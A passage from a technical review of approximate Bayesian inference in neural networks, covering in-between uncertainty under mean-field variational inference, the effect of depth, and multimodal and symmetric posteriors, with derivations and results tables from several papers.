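Toure and Stephens also multiply the KL term by a tuned factor, and they report that raising it can improve detection of shifted data but worsen predictions on familiar data. A factorised Gaussian with a single temperature has the same trade-off in the linear model.

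## Uncertainty between clusters of data, in shallow and deep networks

A neural network, unlike a linear model, can be more uncertain in a gap between two clusters of training points than at the clusters, because its function can bend in many ways in the gap and still fit the data on either side. This in-between uncertainty matters when new inputs tend to fall between old ones, as with measurements spread over time or across a map. The number of hidden layers determines whether a factorised Gaussian can express it. Researchers disagree about whether training finds it in deep networks.

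### Why the gap needs correlated weights

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a workshop paper, explain the difficulty with a network of two hidden units. One unit is enough to show it. Suppose the data are many observations of 0 at x = −1 and many of 1 at x = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the network is

f(x) = w · max(0, x + v).

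This function is flat up to x = −v, bends there, and then rises with slope w. It fits both clusters whenever the bend lies between them and w(1 + v) = 1. The table shows three settings that fit equally well, and what happens if v changes while w stays at 1:

| v | Position of the bend | w that fits | f(0.5) with that w | f(1) with that w | f(1) if w stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 |
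| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The data don't constrain where in the gap the bend is, so the exact posterior includes many positions. The resulting functions differ in the gap, and they agree at the clusters only because w compensates for every change in v.

A factorised Gaussian cannot make w vary with v. If v has a standard deviation of 0.5 and w is fixed at 1, f(1) also has a standard deviation of 0.5, which lowers the expected log-likelihood of every observation at x = 1 by 12.5 nats. Reducing the standard deviation of v to 0.05 adds about 2.2 nats to the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior, and this increase is the same however many observations there are. Training therefore fixes the position of the bend, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap. Foong and colleagues add that in larger networks, MFVI tends to switch off hidden units because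 this leaves fewer weights that need precise values.

### A limit for one hidden layer

In their longer paper, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and colleagues turn this difficulty into a theorem. It concerns a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, any number of inputs and hidden units, and an independent Gaussian on every weight and bias. Take a point r on the straight line segment between two inputs p and q, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

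- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q.
- The segment crosses a plane x_d = 0 at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q. In other words, p and q differ only in coordinate d, which has opposite signs at the two points.

Then

V[f(r)] ≤ V[f(p)] + V[f(q)],

where V is the predictive variance. With one input, clusters at −1 and 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 at each, the standard deviation anywhere between them is at most 0.14. The exact posterior could make it ten times larger.

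The theorem's limit on the variance depends on where the origin lies. For clusters at −1 and 3, it applies only between −1 and 1, and for clusters at 1 and 3 there is no limit. This restriction matters less in practice because people usually shift their inputs to have a mean of zero, which puts the origin in the middle of the data.

The limit applies to every factorised Gaussian, however it was trained. Foong and colleagues checked this by training the means and variances of a 50-unit network to match a target variance function that was high in the gap, instead of optimising the ELBO. The best fit had too little variance near the origin and too much further out.

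### Why the limit holds

The proof splits the variance into two parts according to the first-layer weights, which we can call θ:

V[f(x)] = E[V[f(x) | θ]] + V[E[f(x) | θ]].

The first part is the uncertainty from the output weights once θ is known. If aᵢ is the total input to hidden unit i, wᵢ its output weight and b the output bias, then for any given θ

V[f(x) | θ] = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ)² + Var(b).

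For a fixed θ, each aᵢ is a straight-line function of x. The square of max(0, aᵢ) is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, so the first part is convex in x. Inside a gap, it therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the gap's two edges.

The second part is the uncertainty from θ itself. Because the units have independent weights, it equals

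Σ E[wᵢ]² · Var(max(0, aᵢ)).

These terms are not convex, but they can be bounded along the lines that the theorem allows. Let λ be the position along the line, with λ = 0 at the origin or at the plane. Every coordinate of x is then either proportional to λ or constant, so the mean of aᵢ is linear in λ and its variance has the form Aλ² + B, which is smallest at λ = 0. If the mean of aᵢ rises towards q, the variance of the unit's output at r is at most its variance at q. If the mean rises towards p, the variance at r is at most the variance at p. A network usually has units of both kinds, so the bound has to be the sum of the two variances and not just the larger one.

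Correlated output weights would add terms of the form 2 Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) · max(0, aᵢ) · max(0, aⱼ) to the first part. These can be negative, so they can cancel most of the variance at the clusters while leaving it high between them. Foong and colleagues isolated this effect in the 2019 workshop paper by fixing the first-layer weights at single values and fitting the output weights in two ways. With independent output weights, the variance was convex, as the formula implies. With exact Bayesian linear regression, which keeps the correlations, the variance rose in the gap between clusters even though the first layer had no uncertainty.

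The longer paper's appendix states a broader version of the theorem, which allows each output weight to depend on the first-layer weights, but this version cannot be right as stated. The one-unit network above is a counterexample when v has a small variance and w is always close to 1/(1 + v). It meets the assumptions, yet the variance is almost zero at both clusters and positive between them. The proof treats the average of each output weight as a constant, which is true when all the weights are independent, so the theorem for factorised Gaussians is unaffected.

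### What exact inference does in the gap

The theorem would be harmless if the exact posterior also lacked in-between uncertainty, as it does in linear regression. Foong and colleagues tested this on the small regression problem where HMC and the infinite-width limit almost coincide, which has two clusters of points centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1). HMC and the infinite-width limit were both much less certain near the origin than at the data, while MFVI was equally confident in both places.

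The theorem covers only certain lines, so they repeated the comparison with clusters at random positions in five dimensions. Along the lines joining these clusters, MFVI was often more confident between the clusters than at them, whereas the uncertainty of the infinite-width limit grew between them, as before. The failure therefore extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, at least in small regression problems.

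A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix recovers part of the missing uncertainty. In the workshop paper's experiment on two clusters of points from a sine curve, variational training with such a Gaussian gave more uncertainty between the clusters than MFVI did, but slightly too much at the data. This may be because weights that fit the data often lie on a curve, such as w = 1/(1 + v), which a Gaussian can only approximate.

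### Linearised Laplace and the gap splits

The method that did best in the workshop paper dates from the early 1990s. The linearised Laplace approximation first trains an ordinary network to find the single most probable weight setting. It then takes g(x), the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights, at every training input, and builds a covariance matrix Σ from

Σ⁻¹ = (1/σ²) Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ + P,

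where σ² is the noise variance and P is a diagonal matrix of prior precisions. The predictive variance at a new input is g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x). These are the formulas for exact Bayesian linear regression with g(x) as the input vector. The method therefore keeps every correlation between weights, and adding the uncertainty does not disturb the fit to the data.

Foong and colleagues found that drawing weights from this Gaussian and running the full network with them usually gave worse predictions than the linear version. With ReLU units, the gradient, and therefore the linear version's variance, jumps as x changes, so they used the smooth tanh function instead. Inverting the matrix also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. This is manageable for the 801 weights and biases of a network with 14 inputs and 50 hidden units, but infeasible for a million.

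They tested the methods on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository. The usual test set is a random sample of the data, so it contains few inputs that lie in a gap. Foong and colleagues therefore made "gap splits". For each input feature, they sorted the data by that feature, removed the middle third as the test set and trained on the outer two thirds. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test point, in nats, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units on the two datasets where the methods differed most:

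| Method | Energy, random test set | Energy, gap | Naval, random test set | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −1.1 | −104.5 | 5.5 | −260.3 |
| MFVI | −0.8 | −100.2 | 5.8 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | −1.8 | −9.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −15.7 |

MFVI was among the best methods on the random test sets, but on the gaps in the energy and naval datasets it did no better than a network with no weight uncertainty. A log-likelihood of −385 corresponds to errors of nearly 30 predicted standard deviations. MFVI still did badly with two hidden layers, a case the theorem does not cover, with a log-likelihood of −206 on naval.

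Linearised Laplace avoided failures of this size, but its score of −15.7 still corresponds to errors of six or seven predicted standard deviations and is far worse than its score on the random test set. The full-covariance Gaussian did best on the naval gap and worst on the random test sets, probably because it was hard to optimise and fitted the data poorly. The energy results vary a lot between splits (the standard error for MFVI is 59 nats), so the naval results are firmer evidence. On the other seven datasets, MFVI and linearised Laplace did about equally well on the gaps. A gap in the inputs therefore becomes dangerous when the function does something there that the data outside the gap do not suggest.

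### Choosing which points to label

In active learning, a model repeatedly picks the unlabelled input it is least certain about, receives the label and retrains. If its uncertainty is wrong, it wastes labels. Foong and colleagues ran this procedure on the naval data, which has 11,934 points with 14 inputs, mostly spread out along a single direction. Each run started with five random labelled points and added 50 more, one at a time. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

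| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width limit, points chosen by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite-width limit, random points | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MFVI, points chosen by uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI, random points | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

A one-layer network trained with MFVI predicts nearly as well as exact inference in the infinite-width limit when its training points are chosen at random, but barely better than guessing the average when it chooses them itself. The naval inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the network was most confident about unlabelled clusters near the origin. It was least confident about distant clusters that it had already sampled heavily, so it kept choosing points from them and never sampled many of the others. The infinite-width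 model chose points from every cluster and cut its error to a third.

With extra layers, choosing by uncertainty does less harm but brings no benefit over choosing at random. The two perform equally well at four layers, partly because random selection gets worse with depth.

Sebastian Farquhar's 2022 thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues against using active learning to test posterior quality, partly because a training set chosen by the model is a biased sample of the data. This bias can help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the posterior. It could explain some of the differences in the table, but the infinite-width model also trained on data it chose and gained a great deal. The pattern of neglected clusters also matches the theorem's prediction for one layer.

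### Two hidden layers remove the limit

The one-layer proof relies on the total input to each hidden unit being a linear function of x. In a second hidden layer, this input can have any shape, and Foong and colleagues prove that this removes the restriction. Let g be any continuous function and h any continuous, non-negative function on a closed and bounded region of input space. For any positive tolerance, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a factorised Gaussian whose predictive mean is within that tolerance of g, and whose predictive variance is within it of h, everywhere in the region.

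The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

1. Give all the weights in the first two layers very small variances, so that these layers compute almost fixed functions of x.
2. Choose the means of those weights so that the first unit outputs g(x) minus the minimum of g, and the second outputs √h(x). Ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function, so such means exist if the first layer is wide enough.
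3. Give the first unit's output weight a mean of 1 and a variance near 0, and set the output bias to the minimum of g.
4. Give the second unit's output weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The first unit and the bias then add up to g(x). The second unit contributes a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by √h(x), so the output has variance h(x). The second unit only has to output the tent-shaped function 1 − 0.9|x| to give a standard deviation of 0.1 at clusters at x = −1 and x = 1, and a standard deviation of 1 at the origin.

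This shows that independence does not prevent a two-layer network from having the right variance at each input, but the theorem covers only the mean and variance. In the example, every function drawn from q is the mean function plus a multiple of the same tent, so the outputs at −0.5 and 0.5 always move together, although nothing in the data links them.

Variational training is also unlikely to find this construction. A network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 weights and biases, and all but one of them need a tiny variance. If each has a standard deviation one hundredth of the prior's, the KL term is about 11,000 nats before counting the means. A q with a less accurate variance function and much larger weight variances could easily have a higher ELBO.

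### The case for depth

Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal make the strongest case for factorised Gaussians in *Liberty or Depth*. They argue that a rich distribution over functions can come from either a complicated distribution over the weights of a simple network or a simple distribution over the weights of a complicated one. They prefer the second option because, in standard software, adding depth takes little computation while covariance matrices take a lot.

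They start with networks that have no non-linear units, where the layers multiply together into one matrix. Take again a product of three matrices, M = ABC, in which only B is random, with independent entries. Then

Cov(M_ab, M_cd) = Σᵢⱼ A_ai A_ci Var(B_ij) C_jb C_jd,

which is generally not zero. Three layers of independent weights can therefore produce correlations between every pair of entries of M. With only two layers, entries that share neither a row nor a column remain uncorrelated, as in the low-rank method of Toure and Stephens. The negatively correlated pair of weights in the last section needs just one extra layer, which computes the sum and the difference of the two inputs.

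However, these correlations cannot take every possible form. With 16 units per layer, three factorised layers have 1,536 parameters, while a full covariance matrix for one layer has 32,896 distinct entries. Farquhar, Smith and Gal do not show that depth can reproduce every such matrix.

They extend the argument to real networks by using the fact that a network of ReLU-like units is linear within small regions of input space, where the same units stay switched on. Within such a region the layers again multiply into a single matrix. They prove that all the entries of this matrix can be correlated with one another if the units never output exactly zero, as with leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs. They expect the same of ordinary ReLUs but cannot prove it. The correlations did appear in networks they trained with MFVI on small pictures of clothing.

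Farquhar, Smith and Gal also strengthen the theorem on two hidden layers by matching the whole probability density of the output at each input, where Foong and colleagues match only its mean and variance. Their result requires mild conditions on the density and enough width. One random weight supplies the noise, and the rest of the network transforms it into the required distribution. They acknowledge that the network may need to be extremely wide with tiny weight variances, and that its ELBO may be very low, so variational training might not find it.

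### Are deep posteriors closer to independent?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal also tested whether the exact posterior becomes easier to approximate with depth. They ran HMC on networks with one to ten hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then fitted a Gaussian with full covariance to the main cluster of samples, found the best factorised Gaussian for it, and measured how much worse the factorised one was. The gap was large for shallow networks and shrank rapidly with depth, measured by either KL divergence or the distance between samples.

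This is the most direct evidence on their side, but several features of the experiment weaken it:

- Every chain started at a solution that MFVI had found, so the samples come from a part of the posterior that already suited a factorised Gaussian.
- For ReLU networks the accuracy of the HMC samples fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 93% with seven and 75% with ten, so the samples from the deepest networks are unreliable.
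- Each full covariance matrix has about 500,000 entries, estimated from at most 1,000 samples.
- The error is measured in weight space. In the equal-correlation example of Margossian and Saul, a KL divergence of only 4 nats went with variances ten times too small.

The decline was already clear at moderate depths, where accuracy was still high, so I would not dismiss the trend. It shows that deep networks have some solutions with nearly independent weights.

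The thesis extends the test to larger networks, using the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues published. In a recurrent network for film reviews, correlations within most layers were close to zero. In the 20-layer image classifier, the early layers looked nearly independent, but the middle and later layers had clear correlations. Farquhar notes that these correlations could be artefacts of having only 150 samples per chain on one of the datasets. He could examine only layers with at most 1,000 weights.

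### Comparisons on ImageNet

If correlations mattered for large networks, methods that keep them should predict better. Farquhar, Smith and Gal collected published ImageNet results for pairs of methods on the same network. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent passes through late in training, either with variances only or with some of the correlations as well. Noisy K-FAC is a variational method with a matrix-normal q:

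| Network | Method | Correlations | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | None | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Matrix-normal | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | None | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | None | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
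| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Correlations do not improve accuracy in any of the three pairs. *Liberty or Depth* describes the differences in the other two measures as marginal, but correlations at least halve the calibration error in both SWAG pairs, and calibration is the measure most relevant to the question. VOGN does better than Noisy K-FAC, but the two differ in much more than their covariance, and VOGN's results come from a tempered likelihood. On CIFAR-10, correlations reduced SWAG's calibration error from 0.027 to 0.016 in one network but raised it from 0.005 to 0.009 in another.

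These results support the modest conclusion that correlations add little to accuracy in large image classifiers. They are weaker evidence about variational training, since SWAG does not maximise an ELBO. Farquhar acknowledges in the thesis that MFVI is "rarely used in practice because of poor results", and attributes this partly to difficulties with optimisation, some of which IVON has since removed.

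### What training finds in deep networks

Foong and colleagues compared MFVI with a reference, the infinite-width limit, on the two-cluster problem, using networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. At 300 points along the line through the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the infinite-width limit by that of MFVI. A ratio of 1 means the two agree, and a ratio of 10 means that MFVI's intervals are ten times too narrow.

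HMC, which was feasible for one and two layers, gave ratios close to 1. MFVI often gave ratios of about 10 between the clusters, which means its variance there was a hundred times too small. At the clusters its ratios were somewhat below 1, so it was too uncertain there, as in the linear theory. Adding layers did not help. With a narrower prior, MFVI was less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, especially in deep networks.

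A two-layer network can have the right variance function, so if training doesn't find it, either the optimiser failed or the ELBO is higher for a different solution. To find out which, Foong and colleagues first trained the approximate posterior q of a two-layer network to match the mean and variance of the infinite-width limit, including the uncertainty in the gap between clusters. They then gradually replaced this target with the ELBO and trained on the ELBO alone for another 100,000 iterations, after which the uncertainty in the gap had disappeared.

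The objective is therefore at least partly responsible. The expected log-likelihood depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs, so it does not favour uncertainty in a gap between clusters. The KL term favours wide distributions over individual weights, but a factorised Gaussian can produce large uncertainty in the gap only by giving many weights low variance. The experiment does not rule out another q with large uncertainty in the gap and a higher ELBO, but gradient descent did not find one even from a favourable start.

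Farquhar, Smith and Gal offer a counterexample. They trained networks with 100 units per layer on 1,500 points from a sine curve, split into two clusters. Uncertainty in the gap between the clusters barely rose with one hidden layer but rose a good deal with three, though less than with HMC. But they chose a temperature of 65 after trying values from 0.1 to 100. If the temperature multiplies the KL term, as is usual, the 1,500 points had only the weight of about 23. They present the figure only as proof that such networks exist, and it does not show that training with the ordinary ELBO leads to them.

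### Two different tests of the same approximation

Neither group disputes the other's proofs, but Farquhar, Smith and Gal object to how far the one-layer theorem reaches. It limits the variance of a network's outputs, which in a classifier are scores that a further function turns into probabilities, so it does not directly limit the variance of the classifier's decisions. Shifting or rotating the inputs also changes the limit. Away from the special lines, the limit is the sum of the variances at all the corners of a box around the origin. In ten dimensions a box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners without violating the theorem. Photographs have far more dimensions, so the theorem rules out almost nothing for them.

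These objections to the theorem are correct, but they don't affect the experimental results. MFVI also failed along arbitrary lines in five dimensions, on the naval data with 14 inputs, and in networks with up to ten hidden layers. But even the largest experiment used only 55 labelled points and four layers of 50 units, far less data and a far smaller network than people normally use in deep learning.

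The two groups differ mainly in what they count as a good approximation. Foong and colleagues compare the predictive variance with that of the exact posterior under the same prior, including at inputs far from any data. Farquhar, Smith and Gal compare factorised and correlated methods with each other, mostly by accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration on test data that resemble the training data. These criteria can lead to very different conclusions. On the UCI naval data, the same kind of network trained with MFVI was among the best methods on a random test set but failed badly on the gaps.

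A more recent comparison has the same ambiguity. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) questions the belief that factorised approximations are generally too restrictive, and reports that HMC beat MFVI only in accuracy for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem guarantees that MFVI lacks in-between uncertainty in these networks, at least with ReLU units. If HMC showed no advantage in uncertainty, the comparison probably did not test predictions in a gap between clusters of data.

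## Posteriors with several modes

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent the correlations that a factorised Gaussian leaves out, but it still has only one peak. The posterior of a neural network usually has many peaks, or modes, which are separate regions of weight space that fit the data well, with poorly fitting weights between them. When modes give different predictions, their disagreement is part of the predictive variance, and a Gaussian that covers only one mode misses that part. Missing the other modes does no harm if they all give the same predictions.

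### Why the reverse KL settles on one peak

Suppose the posterior over a single weight is p = ½N(−5, 1) + ½N(5, 1), which has mean 0 and variance 26. If q is N(5, 1), it matches the right-hand peak. Wherever this q has noticeable density, p is half as large, so KL(q‖p) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If q is instead N(0, 26), it has the same mean and variance as p, but about 30% of its draws fall between −2 and 2, where p has only 0.1% of its probability. At w = 0 the density of q is about 50,000 times that of p, so draws near there add about 11 nats each to the sum that KL(q‖p) averages.

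| q | KL(q‖p), which training minimises | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| N(5, 1) | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| N(0, 26) | 3.7 | 0.94 |

Variational training therefore gives a variance near 1 when the true variance is 26. A narrower central Gaussian does not help much, since the best one has a variance of about 18 and a divergence of 3.3 nats.

The reverse KL is an average over draws from q, so a region where q has no mass adds nothing to it, however much of the posterior lies there. The forward KL is an average over the posterior, so it becomes very large when q misses a peak. The Gaussian that minimises the forward KL is N(0, 26).

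The approximation q also settles on a single peak when the peaks differ in size. If that peak holds a fraction π of the posterior mass, the divergence is −ln π, which is 0.11 nats for a peak with 90% of the mass and 2.3 nats for one with 10%. Both fits are local optima, and gradient descent usually ends at whichever is nearer its starting point.

When two peaks lie close together, a single Gaussian can cover both. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Gaussian to two equal peaks of standard deviation 1 and varied the distance between them. Up to a distance of about 5, the best fit had its mean halfway between the peaks and a larger variance than either. Beyond that distance, it covered one peak. Minimising the reverse KL can therefore overestimate the spread as well as underestimate it.

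A factorised posterior can miss modes even when its factors are not Gaussian. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) let q be any product of independent distributions, so each weight can have several peaks. They prove bounds on how much mass the best q gives each component of a well-separated mixture, and find that the result depends on where the components lie. For example, suppose the posterior over two weights has two equal peaks. If they are at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), a q with two peaks in the first weight matches them exactly. If they are at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), independent weights with two peaks each would also put half the mass at (−5, 5) and (5, −5), where the posterior has none. Sheng and colleagues propose training a rotation of the weights together with q, which would turn the second arrangement into one like the first.

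### Copies of the same function

Many of the peaks in a neural network's posterior correspond to the same function. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. With tanh units, so does flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). A layer of 50 tanh units therefore has 50!·2⁵⁰ equivalent weight settings, about 3 × 10⁷⁹. The usual Gaussian prior gives them all the same density, so a peak at one setting is repeated at the same height at all the others.

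If q matches one of these peaks perfectly and the peaks do not overlap, KL(q‖posterior) is the logarithm of the number of copies, about 183 nats. The ELBO is then about 183 nats below log p(D), but q still gives the same predictions as the full posterior if the posterior consists only of these copies.

The slack matters to anyone who uses the ELBO to choose a network's size. It is 433 nats for 100 tanh units, so a comparison with 50 units is biased against the wider network by 250 nats. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) reports eight modes for a network with two hidden units and seven parameters, which matches the 2!·2² copies produced by reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs.

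Rescaling ReLU units does not add peaks in the same way, because it changes the density under a Gaussian prior. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) prove in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that exactly one rescaling of a given network has the smallest sum of squared weights. That version has the highest prior density, and the others form a ridge leading up to it.

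### When the copies do harm

The copies affect predictions if q spreads over several of them. Gelberg and colleagues show this with the network f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), trained on data from α|x|. Its two solutions, (α, −α) and (−α, α), are copies of each other. The point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. When α was small, MFVI placed q between the peaks, which worsened the fit.

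Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, explain why training would favour such a q. They start with a factorised Gaussian, q₀, and average it over all the transformations that leave the likelihood unchanged, which gives a mixture, q_mix. For reorderings of units, the two distributions produce the same predictions and the same expected log-likelihood. Their ELBOs differ only through the KL term:

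ELBO(q_mix) − ELBO(q₀) = KL(q₀ ‖ q_mix).

Kurle and colleagues call this difference the invariance gap. When the copies of q₀ do not overlap, the gap equals the logarithm of the number of copies, so it does not affect the choice among such q₀. The gap shrinks when the copies overlap, and it is zero when q₀ equals the prior, which is already symmetric. Maximising the ordinary ELBO therefore favours a wide q₀ near the prior more than maximising the ELBO of q_mix would.

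They could calculate the effect exactly for a linear model whose output is the average of K weights plus noise. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves this output unchanged, so the equally good settings form a continuous plane instead of separate peaks. Each weight has prior variance K, which keeps the prior variance of the output at 1. With ten observations and a noise variance of 0.059, their formulas give these predictive variances:

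| Number of weights | Exact posterior | Best factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.85 |

For every K, some factorised Gaussian gives the correct value of 0.006 for this output, but its invariance gap is 2.1 nats for each weight after the first. If all ten observations equal 1, the expected log-likelihood can rise by at most 171 nats above its value under the prior. With 84 or more weights, the gap alone exceeds that, so this Gaussian has a lower ELBO than the prior.

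Odgers and colleagues found the same inflation in linear regression, where they derived it from correlation instead of symmetry, and a full-covariance Gaussian removes it. Reordering units probably matters much less in large layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings, so the gap is at most 5,900 nats, or 0.006 nats for each of its million weights. Kurle and colleagues show that every layer of a network also has continuous directions like those in their linear model, but they found no efficient way to compute the gap for a whole network.

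### Training with a symmetrised posterior

Gelberg and colleagues compute a correction for reordered units by replacing q with its average over all reorderings. Networks drawn from this average have the same distribution over functions as networks drawn from q, so only training changes and predictions need no extra work. The new objective is the ordinary ELBO plus the mutual information between the weights and the reordering that produced them, which measures how well the weights identify the reordering. This term is largest when the reordered copies of q do not overlap, so maximising it pushes q away from its own copies.

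Nobody can sum over 30! reorderings, so they estimate this term from K − 1 random ones. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST:

| Hidden units | MFVI | Symmetrised, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.38% | 88.41% |
| 10 | 93.22% | 93.22% |
| 20 | 94.84% | 94.91% |
| 30 | 95.43% | 95.55% |

The gain grows with width, as they predicted, but at 30 units it is 12 images in 10,000. The estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 3 nats for K = 20, while the full term for 30 units can reach 75 nats. Random reorderings also rarely include the copies that overlap with q, such as the one made by swapping two similar units. The experiment may therefore understate what an exact correction would achieve. Gelberg and colleagues report that the estimate becomes noisier in larger models and suggest sampling nearby copies more often.

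They also prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest copy, relative to the size of the weights, shrinks as the layer widens. The bound is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs, divided by the logarithm of the width. For MNIST the numerator is 794, and even at a width of a million the denominator is only about 14, so the bound is of little use for networks of realistic width. A nearby copy is also less of a problem than it sounds, because if swapping two units barely changes the weights, the point halfway between the copies is close to both and computes nearly the same function.

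### Modes that compute different functions

Copies of a mode account for much of the posterior's complexity but none of the between-mode uncertainty, which requires modes whose predictions differ. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured these differences on CIFAR-10, mainly with three convolutional networks that reached 64%, 71% and 90% accuracy. They trained each network several times from different random starts. They also generated variants of a single trained network in four ways: random steps in weight space that kept accuracy high, dropout, sampling from a Gaussian with diagonal covariance, and sampling from a Gaussian with low-rank covariance. They fitted both Gaussians to the weights the optimiser had passed through late in training.

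Networks trained from different initialisations had almost orthogonal weight vectors, although two networks that compute the same function can also have weights that are far apart. But these networks also predicted different classes for many images, while variants of a single network mostly agreed with the original. At similar accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed more than the variants from any of the four methods, and the difference was larger on harder tasks such as ImageNet.

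They then tested the 71% network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers unlike anything in its training data. For each method they took five networks and measured how far their predictions were from the group's average, as a KL divergence:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
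| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian | 0.034 |

Samples from the independent Gaussian showed less than a tenth of the disagreement found among separate runs. However, the Gaussian's variances come from the optimiser's path, which depends on the learning rate, rather than from maximising an ELBO. The table is strong evidence that different starts lead to different functions, but only indirect evidence about Bayes by Backprop.

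Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than many methods that are called Bayesian. Adding a weight setting improves the average only if it computes a different function, so another sample from the same peak adds little. They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem, using 200 combined HMC chains as a near-exact reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the reference than factorised variational inference did. The ensemble's error fell quickly as they added networks, while the variational error hardly changed with more samples. Variational inference was also extremely overconfident between clusters of data.

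That last failure could come from missing modes or from omitting correlations between weights, which can leave a factorised Gaussian without in-between uncertainty even when the posterior has only one peak. The experiment did not include a Gaussian with correlations, so it cannot show how much of the ensemble's advantage came from covering more modes.

### Mixtures and ensembles of variational networks

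One remedy is to train several Gaussians from different starting points and average their predictions, which makes q a mixture of Gaussians. Wilson and Izmailov did this in MultiSWAG, using the SWAG method that Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than an ordinary ensemble. Prediction is slower because it averages 20 networks sampled from each Gaussian, but MultiSWAG had a lower negative log-likelihood than an ordinary ensemble on heavily blurred images.

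Laurent and colleagues applied the same idea to Bayes by Backprop. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with each method once, then ten times independently. Disagreement here is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network on SVHN images, in nats:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, one run | 57.6% | 0.218 | 0.02 |
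| Bayes by Backprop, ten runs | 66.3% | 0.013 | 1.10 |
| SWAG, one run | 66.7% | 0.017 | 0.15 |
| SWAG, ten runs | 68.4% | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| Laplace, one run | 70.7% | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Laplace, ten runs | 75.2% | 0.078 | 1.28 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 75.9% | 0.023 | 0.90 |

Networks sampled from a single run of Bayes by Backprop almost always agreed with one another, even on images unlike the training data. Networks from ten separate runs disagreed more, and combining them improved accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. The combination was still much less accurate than ten ordinary networks, so covering more modes did not make up for a poor fit within each mode.

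Laurent and colleagues also measured how far each method's weights were from the posterior, using 1,000 ordinary networks as their reference for it. The ten ordinary networks were trained in the same way as the reference networks, so their distance of zero was guaranteed and does not show that ensembles sample the exact posterior.

The ELBO itself gives little reason to cover several modes. If the components of a mixture do not overlap and component k has weight πₖ, then

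ELBO of the mixture = Σ πₖ (ELBOₖ − ln πₖ).

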